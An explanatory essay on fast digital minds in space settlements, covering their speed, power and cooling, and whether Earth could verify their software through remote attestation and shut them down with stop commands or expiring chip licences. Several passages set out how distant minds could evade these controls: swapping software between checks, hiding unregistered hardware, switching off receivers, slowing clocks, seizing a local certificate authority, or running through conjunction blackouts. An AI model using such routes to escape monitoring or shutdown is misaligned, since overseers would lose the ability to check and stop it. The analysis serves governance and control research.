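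In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson estimates that ems typically run at 1,000 times human speed. They would run at roughly that speed for two reasons. First, the economy he imagines doubles every few weeks, so a slower em's job would change before its career was over. At *s* = 1,000, a century-long career takes 36 days by the clock. Second, a much faster em could no longer talk comfortably with colleagues across a city. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run faster than most, and speeds to clump at levels about a factor of eight apart, which would put the neighbouring groups at around 125 and 8,000.

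Both pressures come from life in a large, fast-growing city. Minds in a small outpost on Mars would not need to talk across a city, so they could run faster if they had the power. The outpost's economy might also grow slowly, which would give them less reason to. The figure of 1,000 therefore applies less well to distant minds than to the ones Hanson was describing.

Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete after about a subjective century, and then to retire to a slower speed. Running slowly costs very little, but Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that even a very slow mind needs a full-sized memory. Once memory is the main cost, slowing down further saves little. Hanson used her figures for the brain to put the slowest worthwhile speed at about a ten-billionth of human speed, with an enormous range on either side. At that speed, a thousand years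 on Earth would feel like about three seconds.

Retirees wouldn't need to run nearly that slowly for light-speed delays within the solar system to feel short. A milli-em near Neptune would experience only about half a minute's wait for an answer from Earth.

### Power and heat far from the Sun

Sunlight weakens with the square of distance from the Sun. Mars gets about 43 per cent as much as Earth, Jupiter under 4 per cent and Neptune about a nine-hundredth. With solar panels that convert 30 per cent of the light, one of Henson's 20-kilowatt minds would need about 50 square metres of panel near Earth and 44,000 square metres, or six football pitches, at Neptune. A nuclear reactor would avoid this problem, but someone would have to send it there and keep it fuelled.

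Waste heat is harder to avoid. Henson put his minds in the deep ocean so that cold water could cool them, and one reader of *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* objected that computers floating in space would have no such coolant. In a vacuum, heat can leave only as radiation, and a surface at room temperature radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre. Henson's 28 million minds draw 540 billion watts in total and are housed in a sphere with a surface of about 0.28 square kilometres. In space, they would need nearly 1,200 square kilometres of radiator, three quarters of the area of Greater London.

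If power falls in proportion to speed, slowing the same minds to 1,000 times human speed would reduce the radiator area they need to 1.2 square kilometres. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but either the chips would have to tolerate higher temperatures or cooling them would take more power. Saturn's moon Titan, unlike open space, has a thick, very cold atmosphere that could carry heat away.

Cold surroundings can make computers more efficient. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the computer's temperature, so a computer at 50 kelvin (−223°C) could in principle erase six times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. But a radiator at 50 kelvin gives off only about 1/1,300 as much heat as the same radiator at room temperature, so the cold computer could erase bits only about 1/200 as fast. Today's chips use far more energy than this minimum,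 so the trade-off would matter only for much more advanced hardware.

Hanson thinks that ems would use reversible hardware, which recovers most of the energy spent on each step, provided that the step is slow enough. The faster it runs, the more energy each step wastes, but a slow step ties up rented hardware for longer. In a simple model, a step at circuit speed *v* costs

*h*/*v* + *e* × *v*

where *h* is the price of hardware and *e* the price of energy. The total is lowest when *v* is the square root of *h*/*e*, which is also where the two costs are equal. This fits Hanson's expectation that ems would spend about as much on hardware as on energy and cooling.

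If energy at Neptune cost 900 times as much as near Earth, the cheapest speed for running a mind there would be thirty times slower. A mind that ran at 1,000 times human speed near Earth would run at about 33 times human speed on the same amount of hardware, and a round-trip signal to Earth would take 11 or 12 subjective days instead of nearly a year. This assumes that the power is solar and that hardware costs the same everywhere. If shipping made hardware very expensive at Neptune, its owners would want to run it faster.

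In the short story *Running Hot*, a whole civilisation slows itself tenfold again and again to save energy, and each time its distances seem to shrink. The narrator calls the agreement to slow down perhaps the greatest political triumph in human history. In real life, too, anyone who stayed fast while the others slowed down could out-think them, so rivals might keep running at speeds they would all prefer to give up.

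### Would fast minds leave home?

Cannell and Hanson both doubt that fast minds would travel much. Cannell argues that an expedition to another star would already use more resources than it could return, and that those resources would be more useful for building better computers at home. He says each increase in thinking speed makes the expedition less worthwhile. Hanson objects that the journey would be too slow. A flight to Mars takes about seven months, which a kilo-em would experience as 580 years.

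But a mind can pause itself and experience nothing on the way, and if suitable hardware is already at the destination, it can travel as a radio signal. Readers of Henson's essay suggested that minds could also make themselves more patient, or work on a thousand projects at once instead of waiting for one. Pausing would prevent boredom, but a kilo-em that went to Mars by spacecraft would still miss 580 years of its friends' lives, and probably its profession too.

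The cost of waiting also depends less on thinking speed than Cannell suggests. If the home economy doubled every month, money tied up in a seven-month flight would have to come back 128-fold to match what it could have earned at home. That would deter a human investor as much as it would a kilo-em. At today's growth rates, the same delay would cost less than 2 per cent. Hanson says that faster minds should not by themselves speed up growth much. He also expects the em era to last only a year or two of clock time, which allows very few flights to Mars, so we can infer little from his prediction about what might happen over centuries.

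A few emigrants could be enough to fill space, even if most fast minds stayed at home, because the emigrants could copy themselves. If one in a million of Henson's 28 million minds left, there would be 28 founders. Tim Freeman, another of Henson's readers, expected "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms" and pointed out that if each community produces more than one offshoot that wants to spread in turn, space fills up whatever the majority prefers.

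Fast minds would still need someone to pay for the first launch. At present, the rockets belong to companies on Earth, which have their own reasons for choosing a destination. The Moon and Mars are therefore the most likely places for a first population of fast minds, since both are easier to reach than the outer planets and get far more sunlight. Minds near Jupiter or Neptune would probably run more slowly, unless they had gone there to get away from Earth. Then they might want to run as fast as their power supply allowed, because running faster would give them more subjective time to act before Earth could respond.

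## Can Earth check what distant computers are running?

Remote attestation gives Earth signed evidence of what software a computer is running. It works at any distance, and fairly well despite signal delay. Its bigger weaknesses are that it covers only registered computers and can fail if anyone near the hardware can tamper with it.

### How a computer shows what it is running

Security researchers call the party doing the checking the verifier. A typical check has five steps:

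1. Before the computer is deployed, its manufacturer puts a secret key in a part of the chip that ordinary software can't read.
2. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. A small protected program on the chip measures the software. It runs the software through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes at all.
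4. The protected program uses the key to sign the fingerprint and the challenge together, and sends back the result.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.

*Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) reviews dozens of variations on this exchange. The reference architecture is RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet standards. It describes how a computer can measure its software in layers, all of which depend on the bottom one. A program in read-only memory measures the next program before starting it, that program measures the one after, and so on up to the applications.

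Many large processors now have remote attestation built in, and their signatures trace back to a key that the chip's manufacturer holds. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence is only as strong as the chip's protected area, the checker's trust in the manufacturer, and how up to date the list of approved software is.

The approved list is a particular problem for digital minds. The code of an emulator, the program that runs an emulated brain, stays the same, so it has one correct fingerprint. But the mind itself is data, and its memories change all the time, so its fingerprint would never match one on the list. Attestation could show that a computer on Mars was running an approved emulator, but not whose mind was in it or what that mind was planning.

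A matching fingerprint is still useful if the emulator's own code limits how many copies it will run and how fast, because it would show that those limits were in place. A checker could also ask for detailed logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers registries that record everything needed to repeat an AI training run, and warns that operators could probably fake simpler registries. But repeating part of an emulated person's life to check a log would make somebody live through it again.

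### How Earth can tell how recent a report is

A signature stays valid however far and long it travels, so an old report looks as genuine as a new one. The verifier therefore needs some way to tell whether a report is recent, and Birkholz and colleagues describe three.

Earth can check that a report is recent in three ways. The first is a challenge. If a signed reply contains a random number that Earth sent at noon, the computer must have signed it after noon. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) says that current systems commonly work this way. The second is a timestamp, which needs a clock that the computer's ordinary software can't change. Many chips have no such clock inside their protected area. The third is an epoch identifier, a label that a central source replaces at regular intervals. Each report includes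 the latest label, and the verifier accepts only recent labels.

All three work across space, with some adjustment. The simplest rule for challenges counts a report's age from when the challenge was sent. With Mars at its farthest, that would make every report seem at least 45 minutes old when it arrives, although the computer may have signed it only 22 minutes earlier. Earth can do better because it knows how far away Mars is. If a reply arrives a time *R* after Earth sent the challenge, then the report's age on arrival is

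between *d*/*c* and *R* − *d*/*c*

The computer can't sign until the challenge reaches it, and its reply takes *d*/*c* to reach Earth. If the computer answers at once, *R* = 2*d*/*c*, so the earliest and latest possible signing times are the same and Earth knows exactly when it signed. Each second the computer delays adds a second of uncertainty, or 17 subjective minutes for a kilo-em. This only works if the key is on Mars, because a copy on a spacecraft closer to Earth could sign at a different time.

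With epoch labels, the number of labels a verifier must accept grows in proportion to the delay, according to Birkholz and colleagues. If Earth issued a new label every minute, a report from Mars at its farthest would arrive with a label about 45 minutes old, so the verifier would have to accept the last 45 or so.

Distance doesn't limit how often Earth can check, because it can send a new challenge without waiting for the last reply. At one challenge a second, about 2,700 challenges and replies would be in transit when Mars is farthest away, and Earth would have to store only 2,700 random numbers. Earth could not save effort by sending a week's challenges in one batch, because the computer could sign them all on the first day and release the replies over the rest of the week.

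### How old the news is

Distance does limit how recent the news can be. If the computer measures its software once every interval *T*, then just before a new report arrives, the age of Earth's latest evidence in subjective time is

*s* × (*d*/*c* + *T*)

Suppose a computer full of kilo-ems on Mars measures its software once an hour. The minds experience 42 days between measurements. Each report takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Earth, so it arrives 2 to 15 subjective days old. When Mars is at its farthest, Earth's latest evidence can be up to 57 subjective days old, and 42 of those days come from the hourly schedule.

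| Time between measurements | Moon | Mars, nearest | Mars, farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 42 days | 44 days | 57 days |
| One minute | 17 hours | 2.8 days | 16 days |
| One second | 38 minutes | 2.2 days | 15.5 days |

The table shows how old Earth's latest evidence can get, in subjective time, for minds running at 1,000 times human speed. On the Moon, almost all of the delay comes from the measurement schedule, so measuring more often removes most of it. On Mars, measuring more than once a minute barely reduces the age of the evidence.

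Earth could instead start by setting a maximum age for the evidence it accepts. If that limit were one subjective day, a computer running kilo-ems could be at most 26 million kilometres away, even if it measured itself continuously. Mars is always more than twice that far away. To meet the same limit with Mars at its farthest, the minds could run at no more than about 65 times human speed.

### What to do with an old but valid report

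Most systems treat attestation as a yes-or-no test. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* that this hides the reason for a refusal. They studied an emergency vehicle asking a traffic light for right of way. The roadside computer that decides needs recent evidence that its own software is intact, and its decision is useless once the vehicle has reached the junction.

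Their system therefore applies three tests. The evidence must be valid, meaning it shows no tampering. It must also be fresh, and the decision must come in time. The system labels each failed request as a case of tampering, stale evidence or lateness. A yes-or-no test would have accepted the stale evidence because the last measurement, however old, had found nothing wrong.

Nikou and colleagues connected a driving simulator to real attestation hardware and used the measured delays to calculate results for 60 combinations of distance, speed and age of evidence. When the roadside computer renewed its evidence every two seconds, the system could safely grant the request in 46 of the 60. At ten seconds, the longest interval the verifier allowed, it could do so in only 24. When the interval stayed at two seconds but decisions took five times as long, it could do so in 27. Lengthening the interval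 therefore did about as much harm as slowing the decisions, and the interval is much easier to change.

The study was small, with 50 delay measurements and one simulated junction. The researchers also chose to reject any evidence older than the time the vehicle had left, which guaranteed that every late decision counted as stale. But the comparison matches the arithmetic for Mars, where operators can change the schedule but not the distance.

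Without labels like these, officials on Earth might shut down minds that had done nothing wrong. If they rejected evidence more than ten minutes old, every report from Mars would fail whenever the planet was more than 180 million kilometres away. A yes-or-no test would then mark every computer there as failing, and the minds running on them might be shut down if failure meant losing permission to run.

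Legitimate changes to the software could cause the same problem. When kilo-ems fix a bug in the emulator, its fingerprint changes, which looks like sabotage to Earth until someone adds the new version to the approved list. When Mars is farthest from Earth, sending the new version for approval and receiving the reply would take 31 subjective days in transit. A five-day human review would add nearly 14 subjective years.

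### Between one check and the next

A report describes the software only at the moment of measurement. Somebody could change the software afterward, or change it beforehand and restore the approved version before the measurement. Researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of a city's electricity meters. An attacker makes the meters report false readings all day and restores the proper software just before the daily check. If the schedule isn't known in advance, the attacker's software can delete itself as soon as a measurement request arrives.

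Kilo-ems facing an hourly check would have 42 subjective days to run any program and remove the traces. Measuring memory more often helps, but it leaves less computing time for other work. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon consider a case where the fastest malicious program needs a million processor cycles to get in, do its job and leave. On a small processor, measuring just four kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million cycles. To be sure of detecting the program, the processor would have to spend almost 80 per cent of its time measuring its own memory.

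Their alternative, RATA, is a small circuit that records when the program memory last changed. No software can alter the record, and each signed report includes it. If the last change was an update that the verifier had authorised, the approved software has been there ever since, however long ago the previous check was. The verifier can therefore detect changes made between checks without measuring the memory constantly. Most checks are also faster, because the chip doesn't have to reread the whole memory.

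RATA was built for very simple processors, with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory and a fixed area for programs. A large computer loads new programs all the time, so Earth would learn much less from the date of the last change. RATA also doesn't monitor the data memory, where a mind would be. No record can cover what happens after the computer signs it. On Mars, kilo-ems would still have 2 to 15 subjective days to change the software before Earth could read the report.

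### When there is no link

For about 12 days every 26 months, the Sun blocks the direct link to Mars, so challenges can't get through. Earth can't send them in advance either, for the reason given above. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes a scheme for unattended devices that suits this situation well. The device measures its own software on a schedule and stores the results, and the verifier collects them later.

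Each record contains the time, the software's fingerprint and a code that the device computes from both with its secret key. The records can be stored in unprotected memory. Malicious software could delete or scramble them, but it couldn't forge new ones without the key, and a missing record would be a sign that something was wrong.

The scheme separates measuring the software from collecting the results, which an ordinary challenge does together. The time between measurements determines how long an intruder can be present without being recorded, and the time between collections determines how soon anyone finds out. The device needs enough memory to hold every record until the next collection. Hourly measurements over a 12-day silence would make 288 records, which would take up less than 30 kilobytes. When the link came back, Earth could download them all and have a history of the software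 covering more than 32 subjective years, but it could not prevent anything that had happened during that time.

The scheme needs a clock that software can't alter, since an intruder who could turn the clock back could hide a visit. Carpent and colleagues also suggest measuring at irregular intervals that the device calculates from its secret key. The verifier has the same key, so it can work out when each measurement was due, but the software on the device can't. Kilo-ems would still have about 42 days between measurements on average, but they could never rule out that the next one was a minute away.

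Self-measurement does not fully replace challenges. Carpent and colleagues recommend a direct check just before or after a software update, when the verifier needs the most recent evidence it can get. For Mars, it probably makes sense to use both.

### Why reply times are a poor test

Some attestation schemes need no secret key or special hardware. The verifier has the device run a calculation on its own memory that would take slightly longer if anyone had tampered with the software, and treats a slow answer as evidence of tampering. Carpent and colleagues point out that this works only if the device is one hop away on the network, so that the signal's travel time is either negligible or fixed. *ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) concludes that such schemes are unsuitable even for the ordinary internet.

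A link between planets would be worse. Earth could in principle subtract the light delay, which is predictable because astronomers know where Mars is. But messages in a large space network would pass through relays that hold them until the next link opens. *Future Architecture of the Interplanetary Internet* (2018) predicts that delays will vary by hours, which would hide a difference of a fraction of a second. The test also requires that the device get no help from other computers, and nobody on Earth could rule that out.

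Reply times can also show where a chip is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a system in which AI chips answer signals from trusted servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own.

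Earth could not precisely locate a chip on the Moon by timing its replies. Each second of uncertainty about how long the chip took to reply adds 150,000 kilometres of uncertainty about its position. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that the measurement can be very precise if the trusted server is very close. The server would therefore have to be on the Moon too, within reach of the minds it was checking. Avellar and Grunewald warn that anyone who takes control of such a server can falsify its measurements.

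### Computers nobody registered

None of these methods covers a computer that Earth doesn't know about. It has no key on Earth's list, so Earth would never send it a challenge. Even if every registered computer sent perfect reports, there could be just as many unregistered ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats this as a separate task from checking known data centres. One of its suggestions is to track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. This would be easier for a space settlement than for a country, at least at first, because inspectors can count the chips at the launch site as long as every chip arrives by rocket.

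Later inspections would be much harder. Avellar and Grunewald stress that an inspector can't confirm that the right chips are present without a record of which ones should be there. Even with such a record, the inspector may be looking at fakes. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme involved replacing the servers with non-working replicas that had copied serial-number labels, and one of the men allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

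Avellar and Grunewald suggest testing whether equipment works, or ordering the owner to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The second method requires a nearby embassy. A chip from Mars would take months to reach Earth, which would give kilo-ems on Mars subjective centuries to prepare an explanation.

Counting chips at the launch site stops working once a settlement can make its own. Nobody makes advanced chips off Earth today, and fast minds couldn't change that by thought alone. But minds don't necessarily need advanced chips, since they could run slowly on the processors in robots and radio equipment, or on crude local chips.

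Power use might reveal a hidden computer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes sensors that record how much power AI chips draw. But a few minds might need very little power. If power falls in proportion to speed, one of Henson's 20-kilowatt minds would need only 20 watts when slowed to 1,000 times human speed. A thousand of these kilo-ems would together use 20 kilowatts, which would be hard to notice in a large base's total power use.

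Another approach is to stop minds from reaching unregistered hardware. Birkholz and colleagues describe how a company can send out an encrypted AI model and release the decryption key only to devices that pass attestation. Earth could send digital minds to Mars this way. Approved software could also block the export of unencrypted copies, which would help against both mind-theft and secret copying. This approach would not stop the residents from building new minds, and it depends on no one extracting the secrets stored in the registered chips.

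### Who can reach the hardware

Banks and colleagues write that attestation research commonly assumes no attacker has physical access to the device, because defending against such an attacker is infeasible in most situations. An attacker who can handle a chip, and has enough skill and equipment, may be able to extract its key or change what it measures. Anyone with the key could run other software while signing a report that lists approved software, and the signature would be valid.

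*SpaceTEE* (Michalevsky and Winetraub, 2017) proposed solving this problem by putting sensitive computers on cheap satellites, ten centimetres across, where nobody could get at them. Each satellite would create its secret key only after launch, so nobody on the ground would ever have held it. Anti-satellite weapons could destroy a satellite but not capture it. The operators would check public tracking data every day and stop trusting a satellite if anything came close to it.

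They also considered tampering before launch. Adding or removing parts changes how a satellite's mass is distributed, which affects how it spins. The operators could measure the mass distribution on the ground and compare it with the satellite's rotation in orbit. Michalevsky says this idea needs more analysis and admits in a footnote that satellites may not always be so hard to reach.

This argument works against the inspectors when the computers are in a settlement of digital minds with robots, because the computers are far from Earth and right next to the minds that the inspectors want to check. Watching for approaching objects would be useless in a building where robots replace broken parts every day. The minds would also have plenty of subjective time to study a chip's design, although their robots would then have to work on the chip at an ordinary pace.

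Better hardware would help, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues for stronger physical protection of the keys than current chips have. But space systems have more basic problems to fix first. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026) finds that satellite flight software tends to trust its components by default and has few ways to restrict them or withdraw that trust once they are running.

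The other option is to deny the residents physical access to the computers. Minds on a satellite with no robots aboard couldn't open its case, so Michalevsky's argument would still mostly hold for them. The orbital data centres that companies are now planning would be closer to this than a staffed base on the Moon or Mars. But the minds also couldn't repair their own hardware, so they would have to rely on Earth to replace any part that failed.

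## Can Earth switch distant minds off?

Earth could build a kill switch for a distant computer in two ways. It could send a command to stop, or it could issue a permission to run that expires unless Earth renews it. A stop command usually acts sooner, but it does nothing if it never arrives. An expiring permission stops the computer even when no message can get through, so a broken antenna could also shut down a computer that Earth wanted to keep running.

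### Sending a command to stop

A stop command from Earth travels at the speed of light and works if the computer receives and executes it. The command takes 1.28 seconds to reach the Moon, which is 21 subjective minutes for a kilo-em. It takes 22 minutes to reach Mars at its farthest, or 15.5 subjective days.

The computer also needs time to act on the command. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how the company contains its models from training through to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of the order. That is a good benchmark for computers that a company owns and can physically reach. Even without any delay from distance, a kilo-em would experience nearly ten hours between the order and the stop, and a mind running at a million times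 human speed would experience more than a year.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the system that does this, called Control Room. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. To stop a job, they send its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The 35 seconds come from a cache in this check, which OpenAI is trying to speed up.

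OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output also stops if the control system itself goes down. This stop command is therefore partly an expiring permission, since jobs can run only while their permission keeps being confirmed. The design suits computers in the same network. If a computer on Mars needed a new confirmation from Earth every 35 seconds, it would run for 35 seconds and then wait up to 45 minutes for the next one.

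The 35 seconds also start only after someone decides to stop the kilo-ems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a process if its staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm. With Mars at its farthest, the alert would take 22 minutes to reach Earth, staff could spend 30 minutes checking it, and the stop command would take another 22 minutes to reach Mars. Including the 35 seconds, the kilo-ems would have 52 subjective days after setting off the alert before they stopped. On the Moon they would have 21 days, nearly all of them while people on Earth were deciding.

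Earth would then have to wait another light time for confirmation that the command had worked. If none came, Earth couldn't tell whether the computer had stopped or was still running with its transmitter off. Residents who expected a stop command could also turn off their receiver and later blame a fault.

### Permissions that run out

Computer scientists faced a small version of this problem in the 1980s, when workstations on a network kept local copies of files from a central server. If someone changed the original file, the copies went out of date, and the server could not notify a workstation that had lost its connection.

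Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed giving each workstation the right to use its copy of a file for a limited time, such as ten seconds. Anyone who wanted to change the file needed the approval of every workstation with a current lease. If one didn't answer, the server waited for its lease to expire, which guaranteed that the workstation had stopped using the old copy.

They contrasted this with the Andrew file system, which in effect relied on stop commands. Andrew's permissions did not expire, and the server notified workstations when a file changed. If a notice failed to get through, the change went ahead anyway, and the workstation could keep using the old file until it next contacted the server. Workstations checked in every ten minutes to limit how long this could last.

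Gray and Cheriton also described a way to cancel a lease without contacting its holder. The server regularly broadcasts one renewal that covers many files, and when somebody wants to change a file, the server leaves that file out of the next broadcast. Earth could similarly broadcast a list of computers that are allowed to keep running, and stop a computer by leaving it off the list.

Several recent proposals would build leases into AI chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of independent "security blocks" in each chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design of this kind by a researcher named Petrie. Each block controls circuitry that the chip needs to work, and must periodically receive a new cryptographic licence. If its allowance runs out, the block halts that circuitry, and the resulting faults make the chip useless.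 The switch should be hard to remove, because an attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks.

Nobody has deployed such a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls enforcement built into hardware largely theoretical, while cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account.

Some of these licences would measure work instead of time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that unlocks a set number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. This has an advantage for fast minds, because a mind that runs ten times faster uses up its allowance in a tenth of the time, so the limit stays roughly the same in subjective time.

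A work limit wouldn't give Earth a date by which every mind would have stopped. Suppose the chips in a settlement hold enough allowance to run 1,000 kilo-ems for two weeks. If 999 of them paused, the last one could move from chip to chip and keep running for 38 years by the clock, which is 38,000 subjective years. A licence for distant minds would therefore need an expiry date as well as a work limit.

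### How long a licence must last

Suppose Earth sends a new licence at a regular interval *P*, and each licence runs for a time *L* from the moment Earth signs it. The time counts from signing because residents could otherwise store a licence unopened and start it months later. Part of each licence has therefore run out by the time it arrives. Gray and Cheriton's formula for the usable part of a lease subtracts the travel time, the processing time and an allowance for clock errors. They concluded that more distant holders need longer leases.

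The worst time for the link to fail is just before Earth sends a renewal. The computer then has to rely on the previous licence, which is already almost *P* old. If the outage lasts a time *O* and Earth sends a new licence as soon as it ends, that licence takes another *d*/*c* to arrive. To keep the computer running throughout, each licence must last at least

*L* = *d*/*c* + *P* + *O*

plus a little for processing and clock errors.

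*L* is also the longest that Earth might have to wait for the minds to stop. The wait is that long if officials decide to stop them just after sending a renewal, because that licence still has its full length to run. It is shorter by *P* if they decide just before the next renewal is due.

The outage matters most for Mars. NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft for about two weeks around each solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between the planets. That is slightly longer than the 12-day average blackout that McBrayer and colleagues calculated. With no relay, a licence that must stay valid through conjunction has to last at least 14 days. Hourly renewals and the light delay raise this to 14 days, one hour and 22 minutes, or 38 subjective years at *s* = 1,000, of which the light delay accounts for about two weeks.

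Because astronomers can predict conjunctions, Earth would need only one long licence just before each conjunction and could issue short ones for the rest of the 26 months. If the short ones only had to survive a one-day outage, they would last about 25 hours, or 2.9 subjective years. But the kilo-ems could predict conjunctions too, and about every 2,100 subjective years they would get a period of 38 subjective years in which Earth couldn't stop them.

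Earth could also refuse to issue the long licence and keep the minds switched off during each conjunction. Whether that is acceptable depends on how being switched off affects them.

### Late stops and false stops

A longer licence lets minds keep running for longer after Earth decides to stop them, but a shorter one makes ordinary faults more likely to shut them down. The table shows how much subjective time minds running at 1,000 times human speed could have after that decision, with worst-case figures for the licences.

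| Design | Moon | Mars, farthest |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command, obeyed at once | 21 minutes | 15.5 days |
| Stop command, obeyed within 35 seconds | 10 hours | 16 days |
| Licence renewed every minute that survives a one-hour outage | 42 days | 58 days |
| Licence renewed every hour that survives a one-day outage | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Licence renewed every hour that survives a two-week outage | not needed | 38 years |

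Distance makes a large difference to the stop command but almost none to the longer licences, because a day without contact is much longer than any light delay between Earth and Mars. Earth can shorten these licences only by making the link more reliable or by accepting more false stops.

The relay described earlier, which shares Earth's orbit around the Sun, lengthens the one-way delay to about 27 minutes but removes the two-week outage. The licence would then only have to last through ordinary faults, so its maximum length would fall from 38 subjective years to under three. If engineers could keep every outage below an hour and Earth renewed the licence every minute, the maximum would fall to 61 subjective days.

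The settlement would then depend on the relay. If the relay broke down during conjunction, the short licences would lapse and every mind on Mars would stop until the Sun was out of the way. Earth couldn't send a longer licence without the relay. A second relay on the other side of Earth would reduce this risk, though not if both had the same software fault.

Blocking the link keeps the minds running under a stop command but stops them under a licence, so the residents have a reason to block it in the first design and their enemies have one in the second. With a licence, someone with a strong enough jammer, or control of the relay, could shut down the whole settlement without knowing how to sign one.

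A licence also lapses if people on Earth do nothing, for instance because an agency runs out of money or its staff go on strike, whereas a stop command takes effect only if somebody decides to send it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that chips could request extensions digitally or through procedures that involve people. If a committee met weekly to approve renewals for kilo-ems, *P* alone would be 19 subjective years. Automatic renewal would avoid this, but people would still need to be able to interrupt it.

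Earth could use both designs. It could first send a stop command, which would probably work within half an hour on Mars, and also leave the computer off the next list of licence renewals. Even if the command never arrived, the computer would stop by the date its licence expired.

### When someone steals the signing key

Anyone who stole the key Earth uses to sign licences could forge licences that distant chips would accept. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* identifies forged licences as a major risk. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* raises the possibility of requiring several parties to agree before a chip can run. That would make a single stolen key less useful. But if every party had to sign, any one of them could stop the minds by refusing, so requiring three signatures out of five might be safer.

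If the key were stolen, Earth would have to tell every distant computer to stop trusting it. Security engineers call this revocation, and satellite operators already have trouble with it. A satellite decides whose messages to trust by checking certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a particular operator. Yasmin, Esteves-Verissimo and Shoker (2026), in *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems*, expect space missions to use certificates that last one to three years, to avoid frequent renewals. They warn that if a revocation arrives late, a satellite may keep trusting a certificate that an attacker controls. For kilo-ems, a three-year certificate would last 3,000 subjective years.

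Satellites have too little storage for a complete list of revoked certificates, so they may have to check each certificate with a ground station. Yasmin and colleagues estimate that a satellite in a low or medium orbit can wait up to 24 hours to pass over the same station again. Through a relay satellite in a high orbit, the signals take about half a second. Yasmin and colleagues propose putting validators, computers that check certificates, in orbit, which would cut the signal time to about 0.06 seconds for a satellite in low orbit. No such validator is in space yet. A kilo-em would experience these three waits as 2.7 years, eight minutes and one minute. The two shorter figures leave out time spent on processing and in queues.

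Yasmin and colleagues focus on satellites near Earth and deliberately exclude deep space. Around Mars, a validator would help less than these figures suggest. It could respond within a fraction of a second, but it would have only the revocations that Earth had already sent it. That information would be 3 to 22 minutes old in normal times and up to two weeks old at the end of a conjunction. Yasmin and colleagues point out a similar weakness in a common shortcut, in which a computer presents a stored reply about its certificate's status. The reply may be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

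The second design would put an authority in space that can issue and revoke certificates itself. An authority on Mars could act during a conjunction, but residents could also reach it, and if they took it over, they could approve their own licences.

Revoking a key is another kind of stop command, so it also fails when the link is down. The remedy is again a short expiry time. If certificates on Mars lasted just long enough to get through a conjunction, a thief could use a stolen key for about two weeks, instead of up to three years, even if the revocation never arrived. Officials would have to store the key that renews certificates much more securely than the key that signs daily licences.

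### What the switch depends on

Both designs need hardware that follows Earth's commands even when the minds running on it don't want it to. An ordinary program can't guarantee this if those minds can edit it, so the proposals put the switch inside the chip. Even that may not be enough when robots can open the machine, as the previous section explained.

An expiring licence also needs a clock that the residents can't slow down. A clock that drifts by one part in a million gains or loses about 1.2 seconds over 14 days, which is only 20 subjective minutes for a kilo-em. But if someone makes the clock run 10 per cent slow, a 14-day licence lasts a day and a half longer, or more than four subjective years, and if they stop the clock, the licence never expires.

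Gray and Cheriton recognised that a slow clock would leave a workstation using a lease that the server treated as expired. They considered such failures much rarer than crashes or lost messages, which was reasonable when nobody had anything to gain from a slow clock. They also said that timestamps in messages would reveal the problem quickly. Earth could use timestamps to compare clocks with Mars most of the time, but not during a conjunction, when a slow clock would be most useful to the residents.

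The third requirement is that the minds have nowhere else to run. A switch in a licensed chip has no effect on older chips that lack one or on chips that a settlement makes for itself. This requirement matters more for licences than for stop commands, because a missed renewal gives the minds warning. If kilo-ems had a 25-hour licence with hourly renewals and a renewal failed to arrive, they would have about a day, or 2.7 subjective years, to look for other hardware. They could also appeal to Earth many times before the licence expired if somebody there answered promptly, since a message and its reply would take at most 31 subjective days to travel.

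### Pausing, deleting and mistakes

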